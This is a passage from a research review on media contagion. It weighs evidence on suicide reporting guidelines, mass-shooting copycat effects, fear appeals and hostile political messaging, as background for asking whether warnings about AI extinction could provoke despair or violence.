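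A more sensitive test looks only at the days after a celebrity's suicide. Ha and Yang found that the rise in suicides on those days was smaller after South Korea issued new reporting guidelines in September 2013. They call the finding suggestive, because different celebrities died before and after the guidelines. Only four of their 13 cases came after them, and those four received much less coverage than most of the earlier ones. The guidelines, which asked for fewer reports, may have reduced the coverage, or the four celebrities may have been less famous.

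*Shifting attitudes toward suicide over time* reports that imitation caused no detectable rise in suicides between 2013 and 2017 but returned in 2018. It attributes the return partly to a drop in the share of reports that met the guidelines, from 26.6% in 2013 to 6.9% in 2015. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because if following the guidelines had prevented imitation, it should have returned by about 2015. Ha and Yang list only one celebrity suicide between the release of the guidelines and December 2017, so there may have been few deaths to imitate.

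Scotti Requena and colleagues still recommend guidelines. They argue that guidelines are simple, good value and unlikely to do harm, and that the clearest improvements concern details that other research has linked to imitation. Several of these researchers have worked on such guidelines, which gives them expertise but also a stake in whether guidelines work. Jane Pirkis led WHO's 2008 revision, and Thomas Niederkrotenthaler co-led the 2023 revision.

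The argument for the guidelines is strongest for the rule against describing the method. Separate research on deaths supports that rule, journalists have shown they can follow it, and readers lose almost nothing. The claim that guidelines do no harm depends more on common sense than on data, since the interval around the pooled estimate includes an 11% rise in suicides. That claim is also harder to defend for rules that keep information from the public. Fewer people learn of an important story when it is moved off the front page, and the pooled studies give no sign that editors followed the rule to keep suicide stories off it.

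## Whether coverage of mass shootings leads to more shootings

Campaigners have asked news organisations to cover mass shootings under rules like those for covering suicide, chiefly by leaving out the attacker's name and picture. The evidence for these proposals is weaker than the evidence on suicide coverage. Researchers disagree about whether one mass shooting makes another more likely in the following weeks and, if so, whether news coverage is the reason. There is better evidence that some attackers studied earlier ones, but most of them acted more than a year after the attackers they studied.

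Some imitation of mass shootings may be imitation of suicide, since 46% of the killers in a list of 176 American mass killings with guns died by suicide. But any effect of coverage is much harder to measure for mass shootings than for suicides, because mass shootings are far rarer.

### The self-exciting model

The claim that mass shootings are contagious comes mainly from Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*. They used a self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process, of a kind that seismologists apply to aftershocks. Each event briefly raises the rate of further events, and the rise then decays:

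λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ (n ÷ T) × e^(−(t − tᵢ) ÷ T)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of events per day at time t, and μ(t) is the background rate, which would apply if no event ever led to another. The sum covers all earlier events, and tᵢ is the date of each. An event adds n ÷ T to the daily rate at first, and this addition shrinks exponentially. Each event therefore leads to an average of n extra events, after an average delay of T days. Towers and colleagues looked for the values of n and T that best fitted the real dates, then tested whether a model with no contagion (n = 0) fitted significantly worse.

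The main data were USA Today's list of 232 mass killings between 2006 and 2013, in which at least four people died besides the killer. For the 176 that involved guns, n was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56) and T was 13 days (4 to 47). For 188 school shootings, most of which killed far fewer people, n was 0.22 and T was again about 13 days.

The 13 days is an average, though people often take it for the point when the danger has passed. In this model, 37% of the triggered events come after more than 13 days, and about 10% come after more than a month. The risk on any one day would also rise only modestly, from a background chance of 4% (about one mass killing with guns every 24 days) to between 6% and 7% just after a killing.

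If n is 0.30, earlier killings triggered 30% of the total, or about 53 of the 176. Each killing that no earlier one triggered would lead to about 0.43 later ones on average (0.30 + 0.30² + 0.30³ + ... = 0.30 ÷ 0.70), because triggered killings can trigger others in turn. At the two ends of the interval, the triggered share would be 12% or 56%, and the average number of later killings would be 0.14 or 1.27. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a minor effect to one that accounts for more than half of all mass killings.

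### Clusters without contagion

Towers and colleagues measured only timing. They acknowledge that their method tests for a pattern that looks like contagion "by whatever means", and that flaws in privately compiled lists could have produced it. They found no sign that killings close in time were also close in location. National news coverage could explain that, but so could anything else that affects the whole country at once.

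Criminologist James Alan Fox of Northeastern University told The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, that outside forces such as the economy could cause shootings to cluster, and that school shootings happen only when schools are open. The school calendar is less of a problem because Towers and colleagues adjusted the background rate for season and day of the week where the data warranted it. They also used a running average to account for slow changes in the background rate, but a shared cause that lasted only a week or two would still look like contagion.

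*The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America* (Fox, 2021), a final report to the US Justice Department, makes a stronger objection. Most mass killings get little national coverage, so a model that treats them all as equally contagious is hard to reconcile with the idea that media coverage spreads them. In a database that USA Today compiles with the Associated Press and Northeastern University, nearly half of all shootings with four or more deaths are family killings, and only 23% are public attacks unconnected with robbery or similar crimes.

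Suppose the same share of the killings in Towers and colleagues' data were public attacks, about 40 of the 176, and only those drew enough attention to prompt others. Each would then have had to trigger about 1.3 mass killings on average to produce the 53, which is hard to believe. At the bottom of the confidence interval the figure is 0.5, which is more plausible but still large.

The study also found no significant contagion among shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that such shootings are too common to be sensational. However, the estimate of n for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, with an interval from 0 to 0.62, so the data can't show that smaller shootings are less contagious.

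Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, compared the dates of the 232 killings on USA Today's list with 500 sets of 232 random dates. Contagion should have made the real killings form more or tighter clusters than the random dates, but they found no evidence of this. They also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention and again found no evidence of short-term contagion, though they thought copying over longer periods was possible.

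In *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied that the critics' methods were not sensitive enough. Grouping events into intervals loses the exact time between them, which can hide a subtle pattern. They also reported that their original model predicted the pattern of several years of new data well. This answers the criticism that they had fitted a model to noise, but the same hidden causes could be behind both the old and the new data.

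Other researchers have found little evidence of contagion. Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson found that mass killings had occurred at a steady rate for more than a decade and that some types seemed to happen at random, according to the University of Illinois' *Mass killings happen randomly, yet rate has remained steady, study finds*. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) describes a later analysis by Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025) as finding some evidence of a subtle effect but no prominent one. A subtle effect would fit the lower end of Towers and colleagues' interval.

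### How the choice of database changes the answer

The United States has no official count of mass shootings, and private databases differ in what they include. Fox's report lists eight databases that remained active through 2020. The Gun Violence Archive, which counts any incident where gunfire hits four or more people, recorded 2,957 mass shootings in eight years. The magazine Mother Jones, which counts only public attacks with several deaths, recorded 119 in 39 years. Nearly half of the archive's incidents involved no deaths, and only 7% involved four or more.

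*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) applies one method to four such databases. It estimates from the data how quickly contagion fades, because nobody knows whether the decline follows an exponential curve.

| Database | What counts | Years | Shootings | Later shootings each one triggers | Of these, within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
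| Brady Campaign | 3 or more people shot | 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford | 3 or more people shot | 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive | 4 or more people shot | 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mother Jones | Public attacks with 3 or more deaths (4 or more before 2013) | 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

These estimates are mostly much higher than the 2015 estimate of 0.30, but some are not credible as measures of contagion. A value of 0.90 would mean that 90% of the shootings in the Brady Campaign's list happened because of earlier ones, and each initial shooting led to nine more. Towers and colleagues had estimated 0.28 from most of the same list.

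The most likely explanation is that Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant background rate. If shootings became more frequent for any other reason, their model would attribute the increase to contagion. The Mother Jones data cover 21 years, and 40% of the attacks came in the last five. Boyd and Molyneux say that a constant rate may oversimplify the trend and that a varying one might represent the data better.

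The differences between the databases are also the reverse of what we would expect if media coverage caused contagion. The attacks that Mother Jones lists are the kind that dominate national news, yet they show almost no contagion within two weeks. The Gun Violence Archive shows the most, though it consists mostly of shootings that only local news reports. But Mother Jones lists one attack every 12 weeks on average, so few pairs fall within two weeks of each other and a real effect would be easy to miss.

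### Testing coverage directly

Fox and four colleagues counted news items about mass shootings between 2000 and 2018 in 16 daily newspapers, on the Associated Press national wire and in network television news. Their model allowed a shooting to raise the rate of later news items and a news item to raise the rate of later shootings.

Newspaper coverage did not rise in the month before a public mass shooting, peaked soon after it and faded over about two weeks. Shootings strongly affected coverage, which had little short-term effect on further shootings. Family killings and other non-public mass shootings had no appreciable relationship with coverage. Fox concludes that claims of short-term contagion through the mass media are overstated, but he does not rule out an effect through social media or copying over many years. Because public mass shootings are rare, his data can exclude a strong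 effect more reliably than a weak one.

*What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* (Lin, Fei and colleagues, 2018) reports a strong correlation that seems to contradict him, but the way it measured coverage probably produced much of that correlation. Among shootings on the Mother Jones list between January 2005 and May 2018, the more online articles per day followed a shooting, the sooner the next one came (a correlation of −0.70). The paper divided the number of articles published between two shootings by the number of days between them. Because most articles appear in the first few days, a long gap lowers the daily average even if coverage has no effect.

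The best evidence that coverage matters comes from Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*. They counted items about shootings on the American television programme ABC World News Tonight. Because shootings cause coverage, a correlation between the two doesn't show that coverage causes shootings. To get around this, they used disasters elsewhere in the world. An earthquake abroad takes airtime away from news of shootings but should not otherwise affect whether an American commits one. If fewer shootings follow when disasters have crowded out the coverage, the missing coverage is the likely reason.

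Jetter and Walker found fewer mass shootings when earlier ones got less news coverage. In the first version of the paper, which covered January 2013 to June 2016, the effect of coverage lasted 4 to 10 days. The overall number of murders did not change with news of shootings, so coverage did not seem to make people more violent in general. Mass shootings were also more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest earlier ones. Anniversaries fall on fixed dates, so a recent shooting cannot have caused the attention an anniversary gets. But an attacker who reveres an earlier attacker might choose an anniversary whether or not the news mentions it.

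Jetter and Walker's method assumes that disasters affect shootings only by displacing coverage of them. That is plausible, but disasters also displace political quarrels and other news that might provoke someone. Jetter and Walker also relied on one programme, while Fox and his colleagues used three kinds of news source and separated public attacks from other shootings. Walker told The Trace that it was "not totally surprising" that different samples and methods gave different findings. Neither result settles the question, and both are consistent with coverage having a small short-term effect.

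In a 2026 study, Diouane and Silver also considered what happened to the attacker. They divided 200 public mass shootings between 1966 and 2024 into 128 in which the attacker died at the scene and 72 in which he survived. They expected a difference between the two groups because Fox and others had found that attacks ending in an arrest get more coverage.

In the largest effect, each attack that the attacker survived triggered an average of 0.34 later attacks in which the attacker died (interval 0.09 to 0.81), after an average of about 20 days. That would account for about 25 of the 128 attacker deaths at the scene.

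Diouane and Silver suggest that news about a living attacker lasts longer because of investigations and trials. But trials usually begin many months after an attack, much later than the 20-day delay. The estimate is also less certain than its interval suggests. Their calculation required the number triggered to lie between 0 and 1, so no interval could include zero. Their model for the whole period also fitted the dates of one type of attack poorly. When they analysed the years from 2000 separately, the fit improved, but the estimate fell to 0.25 and the delay to about four days.

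### Attackers who studied earlier attackers

Researchers who study individual cases look for attackers who modeled themselves on a particular predecessor, and some attackers have said they did. Lankford and Jason Silva compared such copycats with their role models. Nearly 80% of the copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. According to ZME Science's *The dark connection between mass shooters and their deadly copycats*, 59% attacked in the same country as their role model, and many were the same age as their role model had been.

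A gap of eight years between an attack and its imitation helps reconcile the two bodies of research. Models that test for a rise in shootings over days or weeks can't detect copying that takes years, so Fox can be right about the two weeks after a shooting while Lankford is right about individual attackers. The gap also suggests that an attacker's lasting fame does more harm than the first week of news.

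Copying of this kind also happens outside the United States. Silva and Lankford (2024), in *The globalization of American mass shootings*, found many similarities between fame-seeking shooters there and in other countries. De Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil (2025) found few copycats outside the United States, and in countries with more attacks, local attackers had also become role models. Lankford (2024) examined the man who attacked worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and seven people who copied him. They were socially isolated, and they attacked only after online gaming and extremist communities had failed to meet their social needs.

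Coverage plays a more direct role when shooters want fame, because the attention is the reward. Meindl, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting*, report that fame-seeking shooters are younger than other shooters (20 years old on average, against 35) and kill more people (7.2 against 3.0). They argue that a young man who wants attention can learn from the media that an attack brings it quickly and almost without fail. This explains why someone might prefer an attack to other ways of becoming known, but not why he is willing to kill, since most people who want fame never consider it.

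Interest in attackers is common and seldom leads to violence. *How not to make a violent copycat*, published by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes online communities devoted to the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999. Many members sympathised with the pair over the bullying they had supposedly suffered but did not condone the attack.

Proving that an attacker copied someone is harder than noticing a likeness. In January 2023, two men aged 72 and 66 attacked people in California within two days of each other, and The Trace found no clear evidence that the first had inspired the second. The criminologist Ray Surette proposed six signs of a copied crime:

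- The crime came after the publicised one.
- The two share a theme.
- They share specific details.
- The offender watched the material repeatedly.
- The offender said that he had copied it.
- Someone else said so.

Surette also asked prisoners about their own crimes. A minority said they had once tried something they had seen in the media, usually a technique. He concluded that offenders get methods from the media more often than motives. He also thinks copying is more common in theft and similar crimes, where instructions are useful, than in violence that expresses anger or despair. His conclusion about motives may not hold for mass shooters who want fame, because coverage can supply part of their motive.

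Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, gives a reason to doubt that even a close resemblance between an attacker and a publicised one shows that coverage had an influence. He argues that a person's existing state of mind determines what they pay attention to, so someone who already has violent ideas may seek out stories of violence and resemble the people in them without having learned anything from them. He would accept influence only if dated evidence, such as messages or searches, showed that after the person saw the coverage, a specific detail of the publicised crime entered their plans or an existing plan intensified.

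He illustrates the danger with the trial of a Texas mother who had killed her children while mentally ill. The prosecution suggested that she had copied an episode of a television drama, and the jury convicted her in 2002. The episode did not exist, and an appeal court reversed the conviction. A second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

Mohiyeddini developed his model for mothers with psychosis, and nobody has tested it. He does not claim that it covers violence motivated by grievance, which would need its own definition of who is vulnerable. But his warning about selective attention applies widely. Someone who attacks an AI company after reading extinction warnings may have sought them out because he already hated the company.

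Some attackers may need less of a prior motive than others. The University of Alabama describes Lankford's study of two attacks on American police officers in 2016, ten days apart. He tested the idea that the first person to act in a sequence tends to be more disturbed than those who follow, who are more ordinary and more open to social influence. The first attacker did have more psychological problems and more violence in his past, and the second seemed more influenced by violent role models. The two men had much else in common, but two cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

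### Proposals not to name attackers

Campaigns called No Notoriety and Don't Name Them ask news organisations to withhold the names and pictures of mass shooters. Lankford and the criminologist Eric Madfis proposed in 2018 that journalists leave those out and report everything else. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) doubts that audiences, who want to know about motives and details, would accept anonymous attackers. It mentions a milder approach from Mother Jones, which would use the name as little as possible, limit close-up photographs and drop any picture that might make the attacker look impressive.

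Withholding a name removes part of the reward for an attacker who wants to be famous, and makes it harder for later attackers to adopt him as a role model. But reports can still spread his technique without naming him. Surette's findings would favour a rule against describing how an attacker planned and carried out the attack, similar to the rule against describing a suicide method.

Little is known about how many newsrooms follow these proposals, and no one seems to have evaluated their effect on attacks. Mohiyeddini notes that suicide is the only field in which evidence of imitation has led to reporting guidance rather than just proposals.

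Public mass shootings are also so rare that an evaluation would struggle to detect an effect. The United States had about five a year from 2000 to 2024, by the count that Diouane and Silver used. If withholding names prevented one a year, researchers would need about 70 years of data from before the change and 70 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If withholding names halved the number of attacks, they would still need more than nine years on each side, with nothing else changing in the meantime.

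The case for withholding names therefore has to rest on the attackers who said they wanted fame or named a role model, and on the rule doing little harm. It can do some harm, because police may need the public to recognise a suspect who is still at large, and reporters sometimes need a name to find out whether the authorities missed earlier warnings. But neither purpose requires repeating the name and picture for years afterwards, which is when most of the known copycats acted.

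## Experiments with frightening and hostile messages on other subjects

An extinction warning gives readers no act to copy, so it is less like news of suicides and shootings than like messages that frighten an audience or turn it against an opponent. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments with such messages, mostly about health. These experiments provide good evidence on whether people follow a message's advice. There is much less evidence on despair and violence, because the pooled health results leave out hopelessness and the political experiments measured approval of violence rather than violent acts.

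### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour by describing a threat, such as a warning that smoking causes cancer. In the 1950s psychologists proposed that fear works only in moderation, because a badly frightened audience stops listening. Later experiments gave mixed results. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte offered an explanation, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*.

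According to Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people make one or two judgements about a warning. They first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems slight or remote, they lose interest. Her example is radon, a natural gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials advised most households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded because they did not feel at risk.

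If the threat seems serious, people then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who believe both try to deal with the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Someone who thinks it is too late to prevent skin cancer deals with the fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the message is manipulative. Witte calls these two responses danger control and fear control.

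The critical point is where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People who feel sure that they can protect themselves never reach it, and more alarm leads them to act more. People who think nothing would help respond to any serious threat with fear control. Between these extremes, more alarm helps up to a point, and then people give up. So a writer could push readers past the critical point by making a danger sound worse without adding anything about the remedy.

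Witte thought the model would explain reactions to hazards that the public dreads and finds unfamiliar, such as nuclear accidents and radioactive waste. She expected people to see these hazards as a great threat that they could do little about, so people who live beside a reactor might deny that it could fail, ignore the danger or join angry protests. Extinction by AI is presumably a hazard of the same kind.

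After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, several European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear plants suggests that people wanted other information. On average, 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public in an accident, and another 43% asked about preventing accidents and about the consequences of exposure to radiation. 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident.

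Fear control differs from despair, because someone who stops thinking about a danger may feel better even though the warning has failed. Some of the voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher may have been controlling their fear in Witte's sense, while others may have had more immediate worries. Witte's model is also of little help in explaining violence, since the most hostile reaction it includes is angry protest.

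### Pooled results from health experiments

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the broadest test of these ideas. It combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each sample, one group received a frightening message and the comparison group received a milder message or none. The paper compared how closely the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour matched the message's advice.

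Frightening messages moved people towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35), so the average person who received one was closer to the advice than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples where the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 in the 154 where it did not. This supports a mild version of Witte's theory, in which frightening messages without such a statement work less well but do not backfire on average.

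Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked at 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (a difference of −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide, so extra alarm may make some messages more or less persuasive. But the result gives campaigners little reason to think a more frightening warning will persuade more people.

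The paper concludes that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. That is true of the categories it tested, but individual results varied widely. In about 70 of the 248 samples, the frightened group ended up less in line with the advice than the comparison group. If every message had the average effect, chance would produce only about 30 such results. So some messages probably did backfire, and the researchers could not tell in advance which ones would.

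One small experiment on persuading people with bulimia to seek help fits Witte's account closely. Some participants read that talking to someone would be easy, and others that it would probably be difficult. Raising the level of threat increased help-seeking by 1.40 standard deviations in the first group and reduced it by 0.60 in the second. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so both could be far from the truth.

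Messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that supported their self-esteem had the worst average effect, −0.11 (interval −0.41 to 0.18, from 18 samples). The interval includes a modest benefit. Still, an extinction warning to AI researchers would mention death and might ask them to leave work they are proud of.

Most of the studies varied response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (whether people can take it) together or not at all. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tried to separate them by coding the text of the messages in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said the recommended action works and 0.18 when they did not mention this. Telling people they could take the action made no clear difference (0.29 with such text and 0.31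 without).

A warning about AI might convey response efficacy by saying that safety testing or an international agreement would reduce the risk. This seems to matter more than assuring readers that it is easy to write to a politician. But the comparison is between studies that also differ in other ways, and only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy independently.

Admitting that a recommended action might not work may do little to weaken a warning. In 17 comparisons, the message said that the action could fail, for example that condoms can fail. The effect was 0.23, no worse than when the message didn't mention whether the action worked. If that holds for AI, people could admit that a proposed policy might fail without making the warning less effective. The 17 comparisons included only 1,311 people, though.

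The health results may not carry over well to AI, because a person who stops smoking reduces their own risk, while no reader can avert extinction alone. The closest topics in these collections are the environment and society. In the analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín, which counted only intentions and behaviour, the effect for those topics was 0.06, close to zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Frightening messages about shared dangers may change attitudes without changing behaviour much.

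### Disputes about behaviour

Researchers still disagree about whether to use fear at all. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long debate among scholars and institutions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

The disagreement comes partly from which studies each side counts. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured actual behaviour. Six qualified. In those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (0.71). This result is closer to Witte's original claim than the 2015 result is, but six small experiments cannot show that threat without efficacy does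 nothing.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. That study compared a flipchart about tetanus with and without a frightening section and found no difference in uptake.

These experiments provide even less evidence about distress. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that frightening messages lead to avoidance and resistance as well as to protective action. But avoidance is a way of coping, and it doesn't show how many people became hopeless. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis included any measure of how afraid people felt. In about four fifths of the samples, people answered on the day they saw the message, so the data would miss any distress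 they felt weeks later.

### A climate trial in 63 countries

Climate change resembles extinction by AI more than smoking does, since it threatens everyone and no individual can stop it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on climate messages, which tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people. The fieldwork took place between July 2022 and July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the interventions or to a comparison group that read a literary passage.

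One intervention was a message of doom meant to arouse negative emotion about the effects of climate change. Others made the problem feel closer to participants' own lives, asked them to write a letter to someone in a future generation, or stressed scientific consensus. All participants then reported their belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media.

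For the fourth outcome, which required effort, participants could work through up to eight pages of a dull number-screening task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1% (94% interval 9.8% to 14.6%), the largest effect in the trial. Making climate change feel closer raised belief most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and writing the letter raised support for policies most, by 2.6 points. No intervention led people to plant more trees than the comparison group, and four, including the doom message, seemed to reduce planting.

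Either despair or tiredness could explain the fall in tree planting. The four interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and participants may have set aside limited time for the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five other interventions, not including the doom message, increased planting, and some of the negative effects remained. The trial did not measure how hopeful participants felt, so it cannot separate these explanations.

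The sharing result matters for AI warnings because, if gloomy messages spread further than others, they will make up more of what the public sees than of what a typical campaigner writes. However, the participants only said whether they would share, and what they would have shared was a mild fact about eating less meat and dairy.

Belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, so messages had little room to raise it. The benefits were also mostly limited to people who were not sceptics. Opinions about AI are probably less settled than those about climate, so a message could move them further in either direction.

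Vlasceanu and colleagues cite earlier research in which treating climate change as a problem for individuals left people feeling helpless. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of many climate messages, found that feedback on people's personal carbon footprints did not motivate them to change their behaviour, though environmental agencies promote it widely. If AI is similar, telling worried readers to stop using chatbots may be a poor way to give them a sense of efficacy, because one person's choice obviously makes no difference to the danger.

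### Violent metaphors

Experiments on political language bear more directly on violence. The American political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran three before the 2010 congressional elections, two with nationally representative samples and one local. Participants read one of two versions of the same political advertisements, which differed only in whether the text used mild violent metaphors. In an example Kalmoe gives in the Star Tribune's *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government*, a politician promised to "work hard" to get the economy back on track in one version and to "fight hard" in the other. Participants then said how much they supported violence against political authorities.

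In all three experiments, support for political violence rose mainly among people with aggressive personalities, and especially among young adults. Kalmoe describes the metaphors as multiplying support for violence among aggressive people. In both national samples, aggressive people were also more likely to support political violence whichever version they had read.

The design is strong because the two versions made the same promises, so the choice of words is the likely cause of the difference. But the groups were small. The first national sample had 412 people, about 200 for each version. If a quarter of them counted as aggressive, each version reached only about 50 such people, enough to reliably detect only a large difference, of more than half a standard deviation. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. Three experiments agreed, which makes pure chance an unlikely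 explanation, but one researcher ran them all, and others need to confirm the size of the effect.

Kalmoe (2017) later found that violent metaphors affected peaceful participation too. They made strong party supporters more eager to take part in politics if they had aggressive personalities, and less eager if they did not. The overall effect could therefore be positive, negative or zero, depending on who was in the audience. A test that reports only the average could miss a harmful effect on a few people if everyone else reacts differently.

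People who warn about AI often speak of a race, a fight or a battle against the companies. The experiments suggest replacing such words with plain ones, a small change with no drawback for the writer. They provide no evidence about accusations such as Coxon's "gambling with our lives", which blames people without using a combat metaphor.

Research on openly hateful messages gives a reason for caution about the whole field, because an apparent effect can depend heavily on which experiments researchers publish. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* pooled eight experiments and found that exposure to hate increased negative attitudes towards the targets by 0.41 standard deviations. After the review estimated how many studies with disappointing results were missing and corrected for them, the effect became −0.11, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.32. For negative stereotypes, an effect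 of 0.28 in nine experiments fell to −0.02. The correction is unreliable with fewer than ten studies, so these figures cannot show that hateful messages are harmless.

### Contempt and lost faith in peaceful action

In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) proposed that people who feel wronged may turn to petitions or to violence depending on what emotion they feel towards their opponents and whether they think ordinary politics can work.

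The researchers reasoned that angry people want to change how someone behaves and remain open to reconciliation, while people who feel contempt have given up on the other person. They therefore expected anger to lead to lawful protest and contempt to lead to violence. They also expected violence to appeal to people who saw their group as powerless, since those people would have little to lose.

Three surveys tested this. Each figure in the table is the change in the violence measure associated with a one-point increase in contempt or efficacy, controlling for perceived injustice, anger, age and gender. The rows use different scales, so the sizes of their figures are not comparable.

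| Who answered, and about what | Measure of violence | Contempt (95% interval) | Efficacy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 332 German students, on tuition fees | Own willingness to take part | 0.02 (0.002 to 0.034) | −0.02 (−0.029 to −0.004) |
| 157 Muslim students in India, on the disadvantages Muslims face | Support for violence by Muslim groups | 0.26 (0.06 to 0.46) | −0.16 (−0.38 to 0.08) |
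| 466 British Muslims, on British foreign policy | Attitude to violence against Western soldiers | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.10) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| The same 466 people | Attitude to violence against civilians | 0.02 (0.001 to 0.034) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) |

The link with contempt appears in all four rows, but the link with low efficacy is clear in only two. The popular idea that people turn to violence when they lose faith in peaceful means therefore has weaker support here. The German students and British Muslims who believed that their group or voters had influence were more willing to take lawful action.

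Much as the researchers expected, anger was associated with lawful protest in Germany and Britain and was unrelated to violence in most of the tests. The exception was that angrier British respondents were more inclined to justify violence against soldiers.

For people who write about AI, the distinction between anger and contempt is probably more useful than advice to avoid blame altogether. Saying that a company is taking an unacceptable risk may make readers angry enough to sign a petition, while describing its staff as monsters invites contempt. It is uncertain whether a change of wording would move readers from one emotion to the other, because Tausch and colleagues only measured feelings that people already had and did not test different messages.

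These surveys also can't show whether contempt for the other side leads people to support violence. Someone who already favours violence may come to despise the other side, or a third factor, such as a hostile circle of friends, may produce both. The samples were also far from typical, since the British one was recruited through a Facebook advertisement and the other two consisted of students.

Experiments give some support to the idea that blocked routes lead to more extreme action. Tausch and colleagues describe work by Stephen Wright and others in which members of a disadvantaged group hoped to join an advantaged one, and chose to break the rules when the experimenters closed that route completely. In another experiment, people in a low-status group insulted their rivals more when their position seemed fixed. Rule-breaking and insults in a laboratory are a long way from violence, but in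 these experiments the researchers controlled how hopeless the situation was.

Low efficacy leads people to avoid a frightening subject in Witte's model, but in some of the studies of group conflict it goes with support for violence. One possible reason is that health messages rarely name anyone to blame. If so, a claim that governments will never act on AI could discourage most readers and embolden a few who already hold AI companies in contempt. No experiment described here has tested this.

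The people in these surveys thought that others had already wronged their group, and none of them had to believe that the world was about to end. Expecting catastrophe might make violence seem more justified, because the stakes would be unlimited, or might make prison seem less of a deterrent. It could equally make violence less likely, since a person who thinks the end is certain gains nothing by attacking anyone. Apocalyptic belief cannot be enough to cause violence by itself, since almost none of the many Americans who expect extinction by AI have attacked anybody.

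### Approving of violence and committing it

All of these political studies measured what people said about violence, and some questions implied more approval than others. In the Indian survey, respondents scored higher on support for violence if they agreed that they understood some groups' reasons for it but did not condone it, a statement many peaceful people could agree with. The German survey used a stricter test, asking about respondents' own future acts, and nearly everyone chose the lowest answers.

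The news site PsyPost reports average scores between 7% and 11% on general questions about partisan violence in three American studies. These averages could come from a few strong supporters or from many people who rejected violence with slightly less than full certainty, so they don't show what share of people approve. Careless answers could also inflate apparent approval, by about five percentage points if 10% of respondents answered a two-choice question at random.

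Even people who sincerely approve of political violence rarely commit it. If 26 million adults in a country approved of it and 260 people committed it in a year, at most one in 100,000 of those who approved would have committed it. An experiment that raises approval from 10% to 12% does not show that attacks would rise by a fifth, because the new supporters might never act and the few people who would act may have approved already.

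Approval of violence may still matter because it could encourage other people to commit it. Tausch and colleagues cite research suggesting that public opinion influences how much terrorism occurs. Someone considering an attack may be more likely to go ahead if they expect admiration. If so, messages that make violence against AI companies seem understandable could do harm by increasing approval among readers who would never take part. Experiments that question people individually, minutes after they read a message, would not detect that effect.

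## Experiments with warnings of extinction by AI

Several groups have tested warnings about AI directly. They found that a few minutes of reading or an hour of discussion can raise people's estimate of the danger, and that extinction is a weak reason for most people to sign a petition or write to a politician. None of the studies reports measuring hopelessness, suicidal thinking or approval of violence, so they show very little about despair or violence.

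### Changes in belief

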